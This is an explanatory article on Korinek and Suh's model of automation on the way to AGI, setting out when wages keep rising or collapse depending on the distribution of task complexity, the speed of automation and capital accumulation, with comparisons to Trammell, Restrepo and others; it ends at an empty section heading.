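# Korinek and Suh's scenario of unbounded task complexity, in which wages keep rising

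## What does the model assume, and what is a thick tail of task complexity?

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) describe an economy in which machines take over more of the work every year but never all of it, and wages can rise forever. If human work has a hardest task and machines become able to do it, wages collapse.

Economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh wrote the paper at the University of Virginia. They ask what would happen to output and wages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI systems that can perform every task humans can. They call the rising-wage case "business as usual" because output and pay grow at roughly the pace rich countries have known for the past century. The scenario depends on an assumption about how hard human work is for machines and how much of it is very hard.

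### Work as a set of tasks

Textbook growth models combine total capital and total labor. A task-based model divides production into many tasks, each of which needs a worker until someone invents a machine for it. After that, a firm can use either a worker or the machine.

Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, trace the approach back to a 1961 paper by the economist David Champernowne. Later work builds mostly on Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), where new machines save labor but require capital, so firms adopt them only where wages are high enough to justify the expense. Automation can also help workers in this model, because those in the remaining tasks work alongside more capital, which makes them more productive and raises their pay. Higher pay in turn makes the next machine worth buying. But as Nakamura and Zeira concede, the labor share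 (the fraction of total output that goes to wages) falls to zero in the long run in the 1998 model, which is nothing like the historical record.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, solve the problem by letting new tasks emerge. Machines take over the simplest tasks while new, more complex ones appear, in which people have the advantage. If both happen at the same rate, labor's share of income stays constant. The economist Wassily Leontief had compared workers to the horses that engines replaced. Acemoglu and Restrepo answer that horses, unlike workers, had no new, more complex tasks to move to.

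In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 book chapter, Aghion, Jones and Jones get steady growth without new tasks by assuming that machines take over a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks each year. If machines can already do 60 tasks out of 100 and the fraction is 1 percent, they gain 0.4 of a task in the first year and slightly less each year after that, so the economy approaches full automation but never reaches it. In the chapter's numerical example, labor still receives about two-thirds of output in the long run. The assumption is convenient, and Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that economists do not know enough about automation to say how fast it should run.

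The business-as-usual scenario keeps this constant fraction. Korinek and Suh add an underlying mechanism in which tasks differ in difficulty, machines improve at a steady rate, and the spread of difficulty determines how many tasks each improvement automates.

### How hard a task is for a machine

The model's tasks are very small. O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists "teach theories, principles, and methods of economics" as one task of an economist. Korinek and Suh would split that into recalling the theories, preparing slides, producing speech, grading problem sets, reading the expressions on students' faces and many other pieces, which they call atomistic tasks. They assume that atomistic tasks never change and that new occupations only recombine them. Prompt engineering, for instance, was a new job, but people already knew how to define a desired output, write a request,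 read the reply and decide whether to try again.

Unlike Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, this one assumes a fixed set of tasks. The assumption is necessary because if invention could add new tasks at the top of the complexity range, the share of work left to people would depend on invention as well as on machines, and no fixed distribution could describe it. Work may not consist of a fixed set of tasks, however.

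Each atomistic task has a complexity, written *i*. Korinek and Suh prefer to measure it by the number of floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) a machine needs to perform the task. Human effort is a poor guide to this number. Walking on two legs over uneven ground feels effortless but takes far more computation than adding up figures in a spreadsheet, which takes a computer almost none but requires a person to concentrate. They also allow a looser reading, in which a task counts as too complex because society declines to automate it, as it might with some of the work of priests and judges.

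The function Φ(*i*) gives the share of all tasks whose complexity is at most *i*. Machines at any given time can handle tasks up to a threshold *I*, the automation index, which grows exponentially:

I = I₀ · e^(gt)

Here I₀ is the starting level, *t* is time in years and *g* is a constant growth rate. The assumption of constant growth is based on Moore's Law, the observation that chip performance doubles about every two years. Nothing inside the economy affects *g*, so firms do not choose it and high wages do not raise it. Φ(I) is the share of tasks machines can do, and 1 − Φ(I), the unautomated share, is the share that still needs a person.

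### Why the leftover tasks are valuable

Total output Y combines all the tasks through a formula that economists call CES, for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = A · [ ∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) dΦ(i) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here y(i) is the quantity performed of a task of complexity *i*, A is general productivity, and the integral sums over all tasks, weighting each complexity by how common it is. One unit of either capital or labor performs one unit of any task below the complexity threshold *I*, while only labor can perform tasks above it.

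The elasticity σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and Suh assume that σ is below 1, which makes the tasks complements. The economy needs some of every task, and plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

A small calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose σ is 0.5, the value in their simulations, and A is 1. Machines do half the tasks and people do the other half, one unit of each, so output is 1. If the machines do ten times as much, output rises only to about 1.82. At a hundred times as much, it is 1.98, and no amount of machine work can bring it to 2. Because the human tasks limit output, extra human work becomes very valuable. In the hundredfold case, one more unit of a human task adds 10,000 times as much to output as one more unit of a machine task. Aghion and colleagues call such tasks "weak links" and connect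 them with the economist William Baumol's older observation that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy because their products become so cheap.

It is unclear whether σ is below 1. When people do only the tasks that machines cannot, σ is also the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor as a whole, which economists have estimated. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, summarize the estimates as showing an elasticity no greater than one today, which includes the borderline case of exactly one. Nakamura and Zeira need to assume the opposite, an elasticity between tasks *above* 1, because in their model the economy keeps adding tasks and firms would not otherwise adopt the new ones. Their argument does not apply directly to a model with a fixed set of tasks, but it does suggest that the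 right σ depends on how one defines a task. Nobody has measured σ for tasks as small as the atomistic ones.

### When labor stops being scarce

Complementarity helps workers only while human work is the thing in short supply. Korinek and Suh work out when that ceases to be true.

Let the economy have K units of capital and L units of labor. Suppose that capital does all the automated tasks and labor all the others. Capital then spreads over a share Φ of the tasks, which gives each of them K/Φ units, and each unautomated task gets L/(1 − Φ) units of labor. As automation advances, the capital spreads thinner and the labor bunches up. A unit of labor earns more than a unit of capital as long as its tasks are the worse supplied, that is, as long as K/Φ is greater than L/(1 − Φ). The two are equal when

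K/L = Φ/(1 − Φ)

If K/L is larger than the right-hand side, the economy is in the labor-scarce region (region 1 in the paper), which Korinek and Suh identify with the past 200 years. Otherwise it is in the labor-abundant region (region 2), where there are too few human-only tasks to employ everyone productively. Some people therefore do tasks that machines could do equally well, and a unit of labor earns the same as a unit of capital.

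The paper illustrates this with ten units of capital, one unit of labor and σ = 0.2, which makes the tasks strong complements. The formulas give the following values as automation advances.

| Share of tasks automated | Capital per automated task | Labor per unautomated task | Wage as a multiple of the return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 2 | 100,000 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 5 | about 98 |
| 90% | 11.1 | 10 | about 1.7 |
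| 10/11 (90.9%) | 11 | 11 | 1 |

Labor stops being scarce once machines can do 10/11 of the tasks. The remaining one in eleven still needs a person, but doing it no longer earns people anything extra. Most of this advantage disappears over a short final stretch before that point. Part of the change in the last column comes from capital earning more, and the wage itself peaks when about 83 percent of tasks are automated. Beyond 10/11, further automation changes nothing if capital stays the same, because output is then A times the sum of capital and labor.

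It surprised me less than it might that σ has no place in the boundary formula.

Complementarity between tasks governs how high wages rise before labor stops being scarce, but the point at which that happens depends only on the relative supplies of capital and labor. With equal amounts of both, it happens when machines can do half the tasks. With a hundred units of capital for each unit of labor, it happens when machines can do 100/101 of them. Accumulating capital therefore raises this threshold while automation moves the economy toward it.

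### Thick tails and bounded ones

How quickly automation moves toward the boundary depends on the shape of Φ. For business as usual Korinek and Suh choose a Pareto distribution, the kind that economists often use for large fortunes:

Φ(i) = 1 − i^(−λ)

The share of tasks harder than *i* is *i* to the power −λ. It shrinks as *i* grows but never reaches zero, so the tail is infinite. A small λ means a thick tail, with a great deal of work far more complex than machines can currently handle. If machines become able to handle tasks ten times as complex as before, they take over nine-tenths of the remaining tasks when λ is 1, about a fifth when it is 0.1, and about a fifteenth when it is 0.03.

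Putting the growing index into this formula gives the unautomated share over time:

1 − Φ(I) = I₀^(−λ) · e^(−λgt)

The share of tasks left to people shrinks at a constant yearly rate, λg, which is the rate of automation. Aghion, Jones and Jones also have a constant fraction, but here it follows from exponential progress in machines and a Pareto tail of task complexity. In the simulation, λg is 1 percent a year, and people start with about 39 percent of the tasks. A century later they still have about 14 percent.

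Korinek and Suh fix only the product λg, so the thickness of the tail depends on how fast the index grows. If it grew at the pace of Moore's Law, *g* would be about 0.35 and λ about 0.03. The computation used to train leading AI systems has grown much faster, doubling roughly every six months, and at that pace λ would have to be about 0.007. The tail would then be so thick that ten times the computation would automate less than 2 percent of the remaining tasks.

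The alternative is a distribution with a hardest task, of complexity I^max. The reasoning behind it is that the human brain has finite computing power, so nothing people do can be infinitely complex. In the simulations it takes the form

Φ(i) = log i / log I^max

for complexities up to the maximum. Because the logarithm of the index grows by the same amount each year, the unautomated share now falls in a straight line:

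1 − Φ(I) = (1 − Φ₀) · (1 − t/T)

Φ₀ is the share of tasks automated at the start, and T is the number of years until full automation. Korinek and Suh set T at 20 and at 5, following a forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. With T at 20, people start with 39 percent of all tasks and lose about two percentage points every year, so half of their tasks are gone after ten years and the rest after twenty. Each year automation takes a larger share of the remaining tasks, from a twentieth in the first year to a tenth in the eleventh and all of them in the last.

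### Two wordings of the condition

An infinite tail is not enough for wages to rise forever. Two versions of the paper's abstract, both from March 2024, state the further requirement differently. In the arXiv preprint, Korinek and Suh require a "sufficiently thick infinite tail" of complexity. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they instead require that automation "proceeds sufficiently slowly". Their discussion paper for the Centre for Economic Policy Research uses the thick tail again.

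Under a Pareto distribution, a thicker tail means a smaller λ and therefore a lower rate of automation λg, so saying that the tail is thick is much the same as saying that automation is slow. The wording about speed is more exact, because speed depends on both human work and the machines, while thickness describes only the work. A tail thick enough to keep wages rising at one pace of progress can be too thin at a faster one.

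There seems to be no later version that settles the matter. The Darden School of Business still dates the paper to March 2024 on its page *Anton Korinek*, though it marks another of his working papers as updated in April 2025. The closest thing to a clarification is *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024), written that September, which restates the scenarios. Korinek keeps the infinite tail and warns that wages may fall if automation runs too far ahead of capital accumulation, even if some tasks remain human forever.

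## Why can wages keep rising as automation approaches every task?

Wages can keep rising in this model because automation makes capital more profitable, so people build more of it, and the extra capital makes the remaining human work more valuable. Automation also pushes wages down, so they rise only if capital grows fast enough to outweigh that effect.

In a lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek calls this a horse race between better technology and more capital, which raise wages, and automation, which pulls wages toward the cost of a machine that could do the same job. The basic model holds general productivity A constant, so all growth in the model comes from automation and capital.

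### One round of the race

Korinek and Suh start their simulations with one unit of labor, 4.6 units of capital and machines that can do 60.8 percent of all tasks. They set both A and σ to 0.5. The table applies the model's formulas to ten years of automation at 1 percent a year. In the second row the capital stock stays fixed, and in the third it grows until its return is back at its initial level.

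| | Tasks automated | Capital | Output | Wage | Return on capital | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.8% | 4.6 | 2.14 | 1.40 | 15.9% | 66% |
| Ten years later, no new capital | 64.5% | 4.6 | 2.31 | 1.34 | 21.0% | 58% |
| Ten years later, with new capital | 64.5% | 5.8 | 2.53 | 1.61 | 15.9% | 64% |

Without new capital, output still rises by 8 percent because plentiful capital moves into tasks that scarce labor used to do. Economists call this the productivity effect. But the same workers are now concentrated in fewer tasks, so each of those tasks gets about a tenth more labor, and an additional hour of human work is worth less. This displacement effect is stronger than the productivity effect here, so the wage falls by 4 percent.

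When machines can do very little, automation alone raises the wage. With 4.6 units of capital, the wage peaks when machines can do about 58 percent of tasks. The simulated economy starts just past that peak, so further automation can raise wages only if investment accompanies it.

Automation raises the return on capital from 16 to 21 percent because the same machines and buildings now have more tasks to cover, and this higher return encourages investment. The return comes back down once the capital stock has grown by a quarter. By then the human tasks are again the ones in short supply, and the wage is 14 percent above its starting level.

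In the full model, automation and investment happen together. Korinek and Suh derive the saving rate at which their effects on wages cancel, leaving wages constant. This rate rises with the speed of automation and with the ratio of capital to output. At the starting values it is only 0.8 percent of output, on top of the saving needed to replace worn-out capital. If automation were ten times as fast, it would be 8 percent.

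### Why the gains do not run out

It may seem that this should stop working once people have almost nothing left to do. Trammell and Korinek explain why it need not. Each time the unautomated share halves, the same workforce can put twice as much labor into each remaining task. Automation therefore has the same effect on output as what economists call labor-augmenting technology, meaning progress that works as if there were more workers. One worker counts for B workers, where

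B = (1 − Φ)^(−1/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, halving the unautomated share makes B four times as large, because each remaining task gets twice the labor and only half as many tasks limit output. B quadruples whether the share falls from 40 percent to 20 percent or from 2 percent to 1 percent.

B also sets a ceiling on wages. If capital were unlimited, the wage would be A times B. In the simulation, this ceiling rises from about 3.3 at the start to about 24 a century later, when people do 14 percent of the tasks.

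Under a Pareto distribution, B grows at a steady rate of λg/(1 − σ). An automation rate of 1 percent therefore has the same effect as labor-augmenting progress of 2 percent a year, which is about the rate Trammell and Korinek give for the developed world since the Industrial Revolution. Wages can rise with B only if capital grows with it.

### How fast capital can grow

The model has a single representative household that decides how much to consume and how much to invest. Its consumption grows at the rate

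(R − ρ − δ)/η

R is the yearly return on a unit of capital before subtracting wear and tear, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. The discount rate ρ measures the household's impatience. η measures how much the household dislikes uneven consumption, so a high η makes it less willing to give up consumption now to have more later.

The return R rises with automation but cannot exceed A, the return on a unit of capital once labor no longer limits production. The fastest growth that saving can sustain in the long run is therefore (A − ρ − δ)/η. Korinek and Suh use A = 0.5, ρ = 0.04, δ = 0.1 and η = 2, which gives 0.36/2, or 18 percent a year.

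Wages follow from output. As long as labor is scarce, the model's wage equation implies that

wage growth = (output growth − λg)/σ

For wages to keep rising, output has to grow faster than the unautomated share shrinks. Proposition 7, the paper's main long-run result, gives the conditions under which this happens. It assumes a Pareto tail and an economy that starts in the labor-scarce region. Its two thresholds are (A − ρ − δ)/η, which here is 18 percent a year, and that value times (1 − σ), which is 9 percent.

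If the rate of automation λg is at or below 9 percent, capital can keep up with B. Output, capital and wages all eventually grow at λg/(1 − σ), so faster automation means faster wage growth. An automation rate of 1 percent gives wage growth of 2 percent, and a rate of 9 percent gives 18 percent.

When λg is between 9 and 18 percent, B grows faster than capital can, so capital limits output, which grows at 18 percent however fast automation runs. Additional automation only crowds workers further, so wage growth falls as λg rises. At λg = 12 percent, wages grow by (18 − 12)/0.5, or 12 percent a year.

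Above 18 percent, the unautomated share shrinks faster than capital can grow. The economy enters the labor-abundant region after a finite time, and the wage falls to A and stays there. In the simulation's units, it falls from 1.40 to 0.5.

| Rate of automation λg | Long-run output growth | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 12% | 18% | 12% |
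| 15% | 18% | 6% |
| above 18% | 18% | none, after a collapse |

Wages therefore grow fastest at an intermediate rate of automation. Workers would gain from faster automation in an economy that automates at 5 percent a year, and from slower automation in one that automates at 15 percent.

The thresholds depend heavily on A, and nobody has observed the return that capital would earn in an almost fully automated economy. In his lecture, Korinek suggests asking how long robots and server farms would take to double in number. Growth of 18 percent a year means doubling in just under four years. If A were 0.3 and the other parameters stayed the same, the thresholds would drop to 8 and 4 percent. If A were 0.2, they would drop to 3 and 1.5 percent, and business as usual would be just below the lower one. The proposition also assumes that people can keep building capital forever, which a fixed resource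 such as land could prevent.

### The business-as-usual simulation

Korinek and Suh simulate a business-as-usual scenario with λg at 1 percent, far below either threshold. Output grows at about 2 percent a year. Total wages and capital income rise roughly together, though labor's share slips a little. Capital accumulates more than fast enough, so the speed of automation limits growth.

The simulation shows that growth can continue at a familiar pace while automation never stops. The 2 percent growth rate follows directly from setting λg to 0.01 and σ to 0.5, so the simulation is not independent evidence that the model is right. With σ at 0.2, the same rate of automation would give 1.25 percent growth, and with σ at 0.8 it would give 5 percent.

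Wage growth also takes a while to reach its long-run limit of 2 percent a year. At the starting values, the formulas give wage growth of a little over 1 percent a year, because labor's share of output is falling while total output grows.

The economy also does not move toward the point where labor stops being scarce. Labor stays scarce as long as capital per worker is above a threshold, which eventually grows at λg, or 1 percent a year. Capital grows at about twice that rate. Capital per worker starts at about three times the threshold and reaches nearly six times the threshold after a century.

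### What this requires of the tail

An infinite tail of complex tasks is not enough by itself to keep wages rising, because the thresholds apply to the product λg. With λg at 20 percent, wages collapse even though machines never automate every task.

Korinek and Suh do not say what their threshold means for computing power, but it can be worked out with a little arithmetic. For wages to keep rising, λ must be below 0.18/g. This condition can also be stated as how many of the remaining tasks must still need a person after the automation index rises tenfold.

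| Growth of the automation index | g | λ must be below | Remaining tasks that must survive a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | 0.35 | 0.52 | 30% |
| Doubles every six months | 1.39 | 0.13 | 74% |
| Grows tenfold every year | 2.30 | 0.08 | 84% |

The first two rows match Moore's Law and the recent growth of training computation. The tenfold figure is an estimate of yearly growth in "effective compute" that Korinek gives in his policy paper. It is the product of a fourfold yearly increase in training computation and a 2.5-fold yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency.

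If λ were 0.3, two-year doublings would give an automation rate of about 10 percent a year, and wages would grow by about 15 percent a year. With six-month doublings, the automation rate would be about 42 percent a year, and wages would collapse.

It is unclear which row applies. The automation index measures the most computation a task can require and still be done by machines, which differs from the computation used to train a system. The recent growth in training computation also may not last. It has grown sixteenfold every two years, but Korinek estimates that better chips account for only a doubling, and the other factor of eight comes from companies spending more. Spending cannot nearly triple every year forever, and Proposition 7 is about the long run. Even if *g* is lower in the distant future, though, wages could still collapse before then.

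Wages can keep rising under a wide range of tails, but the familiar 2 percent growth of business as usual requires a far thicker tail than the 18 percent threshold does. When λg is 1 percent, the unautomated share shrinks by about 1 percent a year and takes 69 years to halve. At the pace of Moore's Law, that is about 35 doublings, so machines would have to handle tasks some 27 billion times as complex as they do now before people lost half of their current work. At the threshold, the unautomated share halves in less than four years, or about two doublings.

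### Rising wages and a falling labor share

Wages can rise forever even as labor's share of income falls. That share falls whenever output grows faster than wages. At an automation rate of 9 percent, wages eventually grow by 18 percent a year while labor's share approaches zero.

In the business-as-usual scenario, the labor share starts at 66 percent and settles at a lower level. At these parameters, the formula in Proposition 7 puts that level at 1 − 0.12/0.28, or about 57 percent. But the formula assumes that people save 56 percent of output, and the household in the model would save less. It would save that much if the return on capital approached A, or 50 percent, but when automation is slow, the return stays much lower because the need for human work still limits how much capital can produce.

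The result changes if the household chooses how much to save. For consumption to grow 2 percent, the return on capital before depreciation must be 0.04 + 0.10 + 2 × 0.02, or 18 percent. Capital's long-run share of output is (R/A)^(1−σ), which here is the square root of 0.18/0.5, or 60 percent. That leaves labor about 40 percent. The household saves 40 percent of output instead of 56, which makes capital scarcer, and because σ is below 1, a scarcer factor takes a larger share of income. The two thresholds are the same in both calculations.

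The labor share falls slowly. After a century of business as usual, it would still be about half, and wages would be several times their starting level. Someone who cares only about pay would have little to object to, but workers' share of the economy would shrink for generations, which matters to anyone concerned with who owns it.

In the March 2024 text, the labor share converges to one for automation rates between 9 and 18 percent, meaning that workers eventually receive all income. This appears to be a slip, and the correct limit is zero. At an automation rate (λg) of 12 percent, output grows by 18 percent a year and wages by 12, so the labor share halves about every twelve years. The formula for slower automation also supports a limit of zero, because the share it gives falls to zero as λg rises to 9 percent. It would make no sense for the share to jump to one just above that rate.

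The paper's appendix correctly shows that the labor share goes to zero whenever capital grows too slowly to keep up with B, as it does at every automation rate above 9 percent. In the appendix, the share goes to one only in a hypothetical case where capital outgrows B forever, which Korinek and Suh reject as contradictory. They probably carried the wrong result over into the proposition. *AGI Scenarios*, a copy of the paper on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website, has the same error. With the correction, rapid automation in this range still makes workers richer every year, but almost all income eventually goes to the owners of capital.

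## When do wages collapse instead?

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse whenever labor stops being scarce. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, this eventually happens no matter how much people save. It can also happen if complexity is unbounded, because automation may outpace the growth of capital, or a shortage of some natural resource may stop capital from growing.

Besides business as usual, the paper simulates two scenarios with a hardest task and one that mixes both kinds of distribution. All four start from the same economy.

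| Scenario | Distribution of task complexity | Full automation | Wages | Long-run output growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Pareto, infinite tail | Never | Rise forever | 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Bounded | After 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete | 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Bounded | After 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years | 18% a year |
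| Bout of automation | Bounded and Pareto mixed | Never | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 | 2% a year |

The last growth figure follows from Proposition 7, because the tail remaining after the bout of automation shrinks by 1 percent a year, as in the business-as-usual scenario.

In the two AGI scenarios, labor stops being scarce well before machines can do every task. With the initial 4.6 units of capital per worker, this happens once machines can do 82 percent of tasks, which takes 2.7 years in the aggressive scenario and 10.9 years in the baseline scenario. Investment delays the collapse in wages, but the aggressive scenario leaves almost no time for it to do so. The baseline scenario leaves more time, and labor's share of output starts to fall rapidly only after year 14.

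Output then grows faster than any large economy ever has, but wages stay flat. With ten units of capital per worker, labor receives one-eleventh of output. After ten more years of 18 percent growth, labor's share is less than a fiftieth.

### A collapse that reverses

The bout of automation represents a future in which AI quickly takes over a large set of tasks, such as most office work, while people keep doing a long tail of other tasks for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse much as in the aggressive scenario. But after the bout, automation slows and capital keeps growing. If people still performed a tenth of all tasks, labor would become scarce again at nine units of capital per worker, about twice the initial stock. In the simulation, labor becomes scarce again around year 9, and wages then rise with output.

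The speed of the fall depends on how easily capital can move between tasks. In the basic model, existing capital can switch to newly automated tasks at once, as if an office building could become a data center overnight. Korinek and Suh also work out a version in which the new tasks need computing hardware that nobody has built yet. In that version, wages fall gradually as companies build the hardware, and start to recover when there is enough of it to replace people in all of the newly automated tasks.

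The recovery also depends on who saves. In the model, a single household owns all the capital, so it keeps investing after wages collapse. In a real economy, workers' savings fund some of the investment. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation can continue without those savings. They call this point "breakaway", when the owners of machines and AI systems save enough from their own income to pay for further automation. Before breakaway, a fall in wages can reduce the investment that a recovery needs.

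### Why saving cannot prevent the collapse

Extra capital keeps wages rising in business as usual, so until automation is complete, people could in principle avoid a collapse by saving more. Proposition 5 gives an upper limit on the wage at each stage of automation. It assumes that people build capital until its return has fallen to 14 percent, when the household no longer gains from saving more. When machines can do 99 percent of tasks, the formulas give a limit of about 1,130, some 800 times the starting wage of 1.40. Reaching it would take about 8,900 units of capital, nearly 2,000 times the initial stock.

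When machines can do every task, the upper limit on wages drops to 0.5. Output is then A times the sum of capital and labor, so one more worker adds A, however much capital the economy has and however much people save. With a bounded distribution of task complexity, machines can do every task from a fixed date, and no amount of capital can keep wages above the limit after that.

### How low wages fall

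In the simulations, the wage falls by 64 percent, from about 1.40 to 0.5. The size of this drop depends on the assumption that one unit of labor and one unit of capital do the same amount of any task that machines can do, so the two earn the same once labor is no longer scarce.

This is an odd assumption for a model that ranks tasks by the computation they need. Complexity determines when machines can do a task, but not how much capital they need to do it. If replacing one unit of labor instead took four units of capital in the tasks not yet automated, the final wage would be about 1.03. With ten units, it would be about 1.46, slightly above the starting wage, so there would be no collapse, but there would be hardly any growth either, because the return on such expensive machines would be too low to encourage much saving.

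Korinek's co-author Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, argues that economic theory cannot determine this level, and he calls Korinek and Suh's calculation of it "misguided". He says they take a CES function of total capital and total labor and choose its elasticity and weights to match today's economy. They then take the limit in which capital and labor become perfect substitutes, while keeping the weights fixed. According to Trammell, Korinek agreed in discussion that there is no particular justification for taking the limit this way.

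The March 2024 paper contains no such step. In it, σ stays at 0.5 and machines become able to do every task. Trammell most likely means the floor of A. If σ goes to infinity while Φ stays fixed, the paper's output formula becomes A(K + L), which the paper also uses once labor is abundant.

The paper's numbers support his point about limits. In its output formula, labor has a weight of (1 − Φ)^(1/σ), which is 0.154 at the start. If that weight stays fixed instead of Φ, the final wage is about 0.08 rather than 0.5. Both calculations start from the same economy, and theory gives no reason to prefer either. Korinek and Suh's derivation doesn't depend on this choice, but it depends on how much capital it takes to replace a worker, which is equally unsettled.

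Trammell also shows that full automation need not lower wages. In one of his examples, robots can replace people perfectly, but both work with other equipment. Adding robots is then like adding people, so wages stay the same if equipment grows in proportion. If robots take a lot of capital to build, wages rise, because most new capital goes into equipment that makes workers more productive. In another example, the economy can run without people, but their work still differs slightly from what machines do, and wages rise as capital grows.

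He also gives an example in which wages fall toward zero, well below Korinek and Suh's floor. In this example, some capital produces goods without workers, while other capital is useful only when workers operate it. If the first kind improves much faster, investors move their money into it and leave workers with fewer and fewer tools.

### Restrepo's account of wages after AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI will eventually be able to do any work with enough computing power, that each kind of work needs its own amount, and that total computing power grows without limit. A person's work is then worth the computing power it saves. If a unit of computing power adds $2 to output, and it takes 20 units to replicate an hour of a nurse's most demanding work, the nurse earns $40 an hour. Pay stays at that level while the economy keeps growing, so labor's share of income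 goes to zero.

In this model, people may always be the only ones doing some kinds of work. Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality or the arts, which does not. AI systems eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may not be worth automating. But that work pays less than the computing power needed to replace it would cost, since companies would otherwise automate it. Work that only people do is therefore sure to pay well only if machines cannot do it at any cost.

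Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so the rest of the economy has to pay them at least that much. This is consistent with a 64 percent fall in wages because the two results start from different baselines. In Restrepo's economy before AGI, there is no computing power and labor is the only input. Korinek and Suh's workers start out with machines and buildings, and in a zone without AGI they would have to pay the new, much higher return on them. In Korinek and Suh's model, a worker with no capital earns A, or 0.5, so wages never fall below that level, but they can still fall for anyone whose present pay depends on capital.

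Whether wages drop suddenly depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, companies automate a job only once its pay has risen to the cost of replacing it, and total wages rise throughout the transition. If computing power is plentiful and only the algorithms are missing, scarce skills can earn far more than their replacement cost, but they lose that premium as soon as the missing algorithm arrives.

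### When an infinite tail is not enough

Wages can stagnate even if machines never take over every task. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model machines that learn from data generated by economic activity. With a fixed capital stock, the share of tasks that people do shrinks only as a power of time, eventually much more slowly than at the constant yearly rate in the business-as-usual scenario. But when tasks are complements, wages rise at first and then level off.

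The two models differ in why people still do the remaining tasks. In Korinek and Suh's scenario, machines cannot do them at all. In the model of Farboodi and colleagues, machines could do them but are still too inefficient to be worth using, and they improve as data accumulates. If workers ask for more pay, machines become worth using sooner. Tasks that are merely expensive to automate therefore protect wages much less than tasks that are impossible to automate, and it would be hard to tell the two apart by looking at which jobs people still have.

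Natural resources can also end wage growth. Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as land or minerals, that always receives 10 percent of output. As machines accumulate, they have to share the same resource, so each new one adds less. When the return on capital falls to 14 percent, people stop adding to the capital stock. Automation continues, and eventually there are too few human tasks to keep labor scarce. According to Proposition 10, this happens however thick the tail is, as long as the automated share approaches 100 percent. The wage ends up at 0.14 instead of 0.5, and growth stops.

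In their simulation of this case, wages peak after about 10 years and labor loses its scarcity after 25. These dates do not fit the business-as-usual parameters. At an automation rate of 1 percent, machines could do about 69 percent of tasks after 25 years, and labor would have lost its scarcity only if half the capital stock had disappeared. The proposition still holds, but at that rate, with the other published parameters and one unit of the resource, the formulas imply that labor would not lose its scarcity for roughly a thousand years.

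Trammell thinks the effect of resources is weak because they receive only a small share of output today, and Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Both points are reasonable for an economy not much larger than today's, but they are less reassuring for one that grows 18 percent a year, which would be nearly 4,000 times as large after 50 years.

### When most workers lose

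So far, every worker could do every task. Korinek and Suh also consider workers who differ in the most complex task they can perform. As the automation index rises, it exceeds the limit of one worker after another, and those workers then earn only what it would cost to use a machine instead. The remaining workers share the tasks that aren't yet automated, and their pay can rise forever, but eventually almost no one is left in this group.

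The paper puts the pay of overtaken workers at A, or 0.5, which seems too high. Such a worker can do exactly what a unit of capital can, so the two should earn the same, and capital earns less than A as long as other labor is scarce. In an economy growing at 2 percent a year, the return on capital is 18 percent, so an overtaken worker would earn 0.18, about an eighth of the starting wage.

Wage statistics that cover only people with jobs can miss a fall in total labor income. In Edhan and Hellman's model, a job is a bundle of tasks, and people keep doing the job as long as at least one of its tasks needs a person. Near full automation, total labor income can shrink because fewer such jobs exist, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or even rises.

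In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek, Jones and colleagues estimate how such a split might look by 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then. Wages in cognitive occupations, such as management and office work, are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 33.6 percent higher. The average wage is 9.7 percent higher.

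That average wage depends heavily on how readily people supply capital. It is 9.2 percent below its path without AI if the capital stock responds only weakly to higher returns, but 30.1 percent above that path if investors supply any amount at an unchanged return. Even after four years of very fast automation, wages can therefore be higher or lower, depending on the same race between automation and capital. However, the paper leaves out advances in robotics, so in its scenario people displaced from offices can still move to physical work.

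### Automated research

All of these collapses assume that general productivity, A, stays constant. Since the wage in the basic model cannot fall below A, anything that raises A also raises the floor. Korinek and Suh therefore let machines do research as well. They show that output and wages become infinite in finite time once

Γ / ((1 − Φ)(1 − θ)) > 1

If machines can do half of all research tasks (Γ = 0.5) and existing knowledge neither helps nor hinders new discoveries (θ = 0), machines need to be able to do just over half of production tasks. The simulated economy already starts above that level.

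Infinite output is impossible, so the result shows only that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it. The proof also sets σ to 1, which makes bottlenecks weaker than elsewhere in the paper, and it ignores depreciation. Restrepo finds faster growth from automated research but no explosion, because in his model computing power grows at a fixed rate instead of with output. Wages still rise in his model, since better technology makes everyone's work more productive.

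Wages may rise too late to help the workers who lose first. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, automated research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because physical tasks still slow research and discoveries take years to add up. They consider this a likely lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

### Jobs reserved for people

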